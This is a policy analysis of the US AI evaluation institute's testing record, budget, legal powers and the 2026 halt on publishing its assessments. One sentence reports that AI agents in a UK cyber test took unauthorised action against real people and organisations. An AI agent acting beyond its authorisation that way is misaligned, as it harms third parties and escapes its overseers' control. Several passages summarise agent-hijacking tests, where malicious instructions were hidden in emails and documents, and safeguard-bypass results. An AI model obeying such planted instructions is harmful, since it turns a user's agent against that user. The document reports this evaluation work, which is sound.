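| Sept 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Alone | Security | Early access, length not published | Found two weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed |
| Sept 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Alone | Performance, cost, security, censorship | Open weights | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
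| Late 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Alone | Several, including censorship | Open weights | Matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alone | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | Open weights | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Alone | General ability, cyber, security, safeguards | Open weights | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
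| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | UK institute | Cyber | Hosted version, in the week after release | Well below the best US models at cyberattacks |

The Llama exercise provides the least information about a model. NIST acknowledged that existing models had probably already mastered some of the exercise's benchmarks, and said the aim was to learn how several governments could run the same test together.

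Only two of these reports focus on an unreleased American model, and both date from 2024. Since then, American models have appeared in the institute's reports mainly as comparisons for Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan directs the institute to evaluate publicly. The public record is therefore least complete on the institute's most distinctive work, testing American models before release.

### Credits from companies

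In September 2025, OpenAI credited the institute with finding two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Together, the weaknesses could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That month, Anthropic also jointly credited the American and British institutes with finding ways around its safeguards.

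These credits make it more striking that, according to Transformer, the 2026 reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit several vulnerabilities to the UK institute and none to the American one. That claim covers only vulnerabilities, and the American institute could still have given developers measurements of what their models can do, which is a large part of its work.

There is also direct evidence that the institute was working on closely related models. For a July 2026 report on a Chinese model, it ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, a configuration unavailable to ordinary customers. Transformer reported that the institute seems to have tested the Anthropic model at the centre of the June dispute days before the model went offline. The missing credits could mean that the institute found nothing or less than its larger British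 counterpart, or that the companies left out its findings. In June the White House was restricting what the institute could say in public, so a company might have hesitated to speak for it.

### The joint test of o1

The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the more revealing of the two joint tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes. Each institute ran its own tests, and they compared methods and shared their first findings with OpenAI before the model's release. The report does not give the number of days they had for testing.

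The testers first ran a small practice set of tasks, read the results by hand and adjusted their instructions to the model. They then ran the full set, used the practice set to fix the faults that remained, and ran everything again. This took up part of the access period, but it kept them from mistaking a fault in their own software for a weakness in the model.

For cyber tasks, the testers turned o1 into an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated computer and included the result in the next message.

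The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams had taken under ten minutes to solve some and many hours to solve others. Each model tried each challenge ten times, and an attempt failed if the model had not found the answer after 100 messages. O1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45 percent) at least once, compared with 14 for the best comparison model. Its success rate across all attempts was 35 percent, compared with 30 percent. Cyber experts from the institute, the NSA and CISA then read records of the attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

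The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had kept private. o1 solved 79 percent of the challenges at the level of a technically able non-expert, while the best comparison model solved 90 percent. Both solved 46 percent at the next level up. The American results alone would have suggested that o1 was better at hacking than the models it was compared with, but the British results showed no such improvement, so it was worth running two independent tests.

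The American lead was also only slightly larger than the standard error. The institutes calculated that error by dividing the standard deviation of scores across tasks by the square root of one less than the number of tasks. For a 45 percent success rate on 40 tasks, this gives about 8 percentage points, and o1 led by 10. Because the models attempted the same tasks, the comparison is somewhat firmer than those error margins suggest, but a different set of 40 tasks could have changed the ranking.

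The institutes stated several other limits:

- The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.
- It lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version.
- The testers spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so they may have underestimated what a determined user could achieve.
- The error margins did not cover the effect of designing the agent differently.

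US AISI and UK AISI also warned readers not to treat the o1 results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They gave the same warning in their earlier report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and said that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions. They planned more extensive tests after release, but the US institute's main published assessments include no such follow-up.

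Outside readers drew stronger conclusions anyway. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* described the Sonnet results on biology and safeguards as "significant shortcomings" that raised alarming questions. The biology test supports a narrower conclusion. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts on every type of question except those about tables in research papers. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, a skill useful in medicine as well as to an attacker. The UK institute withheld its biology findings, so outsiders could not compare the two institutes' results as they could for o1's hacking ability.

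### The institute's own test of GLM-5.2

By 2026 the institute no longer relied only on benchmarks made by others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. The institute downloaded the model, ran it on rented cloud servers, and checked its setup by comparing its results with two of Z.ai's own scores.

The table gives some of the results, in percent. PortBench is the institute's own private test. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off.

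| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
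| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics competition | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench and 36 points below it on the private PortBench. The tasks differ, so training on leaked questions may explain only part of the contrast, but a buyer who relied on the public score could badly overestimate the model. Z.ai had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the institute found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that no developer had seen. That correction, which few outsiders could have made, is the best argument for the institute's technical credibility.

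The institute combines the benchmarks using a method adapted from school testing, which CAISI (2026) describes in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The institute finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has about a 91 percent chance.

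By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

The institute also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. The testers hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks, but none succeeded. The institute's automated attack system did better. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

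Results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The evaluation of GLM-5.2 also had limits. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the institute measured only how easy the model was to misuse through ordinary requests. The automated hijacking test covered only one malicious task, attempted by one route. The biology test checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. Small setup choices also affected results, with mathematics scores dropping by 5 to 10 percent without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in this report and 24 percent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 the same month,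 a larger difference than the stated error of 0.9 points would suggest.

### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The institute's measurements had little visible effect on the government's most important AI decisions of 2026. The June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw both models from public use, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Lawmakers from both parties demanded the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

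Transformer describes a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks. The institute might have been expected to supply the technical case, since it belongs to the Commerce Department. Chris Fall, then its director, held talks with Anthropic and reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the department to reopen access. Transformer also found that the institute was only peripherally involved in the delay and later approval of GPT-5.6.

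This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and the institute could have influenced officials in classified meetings that nobody has described. Still, if its tests had settled the matter, the administration could have cited them to answer its critics. In an August letter, five Democratic senators were still asking what public process and standards officials used to judge a model (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

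Lack of money, lack of legal power, the withholding of results and political control could each explain the institute's weak standing.

### Money and staff

Money limits the depth of the institute's tests. The institute said so in 2024, when it asked for longer evaluations with greater resources. Its hijacking test of GLM-5.2 would have been more informative with several malicious tasks instead of one. Halving the error margin on a test like Cybench would require about four times as many tasks, and people would have to write and check the additional ones.

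Yet the institute could work quickly on one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and that they had run only some of their usual tests. They attributed the limited testing to how Moonshot AI hosted the model, not to a lack of funds.

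The quality of the institute's tests also improved while its regular appropriation stayed flat. Its cyber and biology tests in late 2024 relied on public benchmarks built by others. In 2026 it had its own tests of software engineering, agent hijacking and safeguards, though the temporary federal loan may have helped pay for them.

A shortage of money therefore explains why the institute tests fewer things, and less thoroughly, than it could. It doesn't explain the events of June well, because the institute had apparently tested the disputed model before officials acted, and the missing step was between its results and their decision.

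### Legal power

Lau and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the June executive order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. A legal duty to hand over models and fix faults would matter most when a company refuses to cooperate or allows only a few days for testing.

The voluntary system has so far produced better access than critics might expect. Companies supplied unreleased models in 2024 and versions with reduced safeguards in 2026, and OpenAI acted at once on the faults in ChatGPT Agent. But the public cannot see cases where a company refused to share a model or ignored a finding, so the known examples probably make the system look better than it is.

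The government already had power over Anthropic in June and used it through export controls, which belong to a different part of the Commerce Department. Giving the institute its own power to block a release would have changed who made the decision. A simpler rule would have addressed the problem more directly by requiring officials to obtain and answer the institute's assessment before restricting a model. The UK institute's greater influence doesn't rest on legal power either.

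### The publication halt

In June 2026 officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the institute to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out the president's new executive order on testing. Testing and coordination with other agencies continued internally. The source is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. It also reports that White House officials ordered the removal in May of the institute's announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order.

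Some officials resented the halt, according to the same story. They thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing, and saw Cairncross as trying to gain control of model testing. OpenAI spoke to the administration about preserving the institute's role. Sacks and other White House advisers worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the release of new products.

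The halt was only partial. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, and the institutes updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August. The GLM-5.2 report even includes scores for Mythos Preview. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it cites a company valuation from 17 July, so it came out at least nine days after the cover date. An extra round of approval or an ordinary late revision could explain the delay.

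Officials most likely allowed reports on Chinese models, which the Action Plan requires, and held back reports on American ones. In mid-August the latest assessment on NIST's news list was of Kimi K3, and in November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That description is too broad if research includes guidance, since NIST released a draft on measuring uplift the same month. The halt changed little for American models, because the last full public report on one was from December 2024.

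Congress began asking questions before August, the date the Associated Press gives. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) argued that open findings benefit future researchers and the wider research community. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, gave the Commerce Department until 1 September to justify blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

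In the letter, Khanna (2026) objected in particular to the institute's "refusal to publish findings on PRC [People's Republic of China] AI content manipulation". The published reports partly support him. In 2025 the institute measured Communist Party talking points in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, but its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results. The halt cannot be the only reason for the omission, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report appeared a month before it. The institute may have dropped the test to save time, or run it and not published the results.

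Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model carries out an attack could help criminals, and companies may share more if they expect confidentiality. But the July reports gave scores for American and Chinese models without explaining how to repeat an attack, so officials evidently thought that much was safe to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute continued to release its work that summer. It even disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Publishing an embarrassing incident is good evidence of independence, and the American institute has had little chance to provide such evidence.

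The stated reason for the halt also weakened over time. By early August the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, according to an Axios report cited in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, but had not revealed the framework's contents. They were still secret in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute's results count for more now than they did in June.

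Secrecy also defeats one purpose of the company agreements, which is to build public trust. Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that working with government experts would help it manage risks in ways that build this trust, but customers cannot have much trust in a test if they never learn its result.

### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press for its 8 November 2026 story that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the two because they feared reprisals against current staff. The institute still formally answers to the director of NIST and the commerce secretary, so informal reporting gives its staff a second set of superiors whose instructions may leave no public record. The October plan relayed by CNA would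 go further by moving three senior officials to the White House, directly under Kratsios and Cairncross.

Critics fear that findings will be softer for technology companies and that the administration will politicise decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in the posts responsible for such decisions. The administration has controlled the institute's leadership and publications, and the published reports offer some evidence on whether it has also changed the institute's results.

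In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The findings were favourable to him. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than the American models tested. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

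The institute's later reports did not just repeat this message, which suggests that it was not writing to order. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and was only four months behind in cyber ability. It had chosen the benchmarks for the DeepSeek V4 Pro report in advance, which made it harder to pick tests that would make the Chinese model look bad. These are signs of honest measurement, but they all concern Chinese models. The institute would be more tempted to go easy on American companies, and it has published almost nothing that would let anyone check whether it does.

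Some people defended closeness to the White House, telling the Associated Press that it could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more funding. The events of June support the claim about prominence. The people who decided about Mythos and Fable worked in or near the White House, and an institute official in the same building might have put test results in front of them. Lawmakers also seem to think the authority lies there. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* records that in October Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, addressed their letter on AI safety to Kratsios and Jay Clayton, the president's new AI coordinator. There is also a precedent in Britain, where the UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

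The case for more money is weaker. Kratsios has said the institute could use more resources, and a senior ally in the White House could defend its budget request. But NIST prepares its requests many months in advance, so the proposed increase to $28.0 million probably has little to do with an arrangement that began in April 2026. Congress decides the final sum, and some of the members who want a larger institute are also asking why it has gone quiet.

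The defenders also have to account for what happened after April. About two months after Cairncross was invited to co-manage the institute, he and other officials told it to stop publishing. The same month, a White House memorandum on national security named security officials in a passage on AI threats but did not mention the institute. Closer ties had not yet brought influence, though the arrangement was new and Transformer cites reports that the institute would have a "crucial" part in the new voluntary standards. The British example works because the UK institute both advises the government and publishes. If the three American officials moved to the White House and the institute resumed its reports on American models, the critics would have much less to fear.

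### Which failures more money would cure

A larger budget would most improve the depth of testing. The institute could write more private tasks, try more kinds of attack, test two companies' models at once and carry out the follow-up tests it planned in 2024. It would probably find more vulnerabilities and be credited more often in company reports.

Most of that money would have to go on staff. The ten attempts at the simulated network in the Kimi K3 test used at most 100 million tokens each, or a billion in all. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest listed price of $3.48 per million tokens, that would cost $3,480. Even at ten times that price, the tokens would cost about a tenth of the $350,000 that the think tank IFP estimates the institute pays for one employee for a year. The larger expense is the staff time needed to build the network, watch for errors and interpret the results.

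Higher pay would help fill those jobs, but the publication halt makes them harder to fill. One of the institute's teams asks applicants for a record of peer-reviewed papers, and scientists with such a record have reason to avoid an office that cannot publish its main results.

More money would only indirectly affect how long the institute has access to a model before release. A larger staff could do more in ten days, but the developer decides whether the institute gets ten days or thirty. Congress could set a minimum period by law, or the institute could negotiate one when it next revises the agreements.

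Fixing the remaining failures requires permission rather than more money. The institute already writes up its findings for developers and security agencies, so a short public version would take some staff time and little else. Officials could tell Congress what the secret framework requires the institute to do and whether anyone must read its results before restricting a model. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether AI companies keep the promises they made in September under the president's voluntary safety pact. It could give the institute that job, but a staff of a few dozen would need more money to do it.
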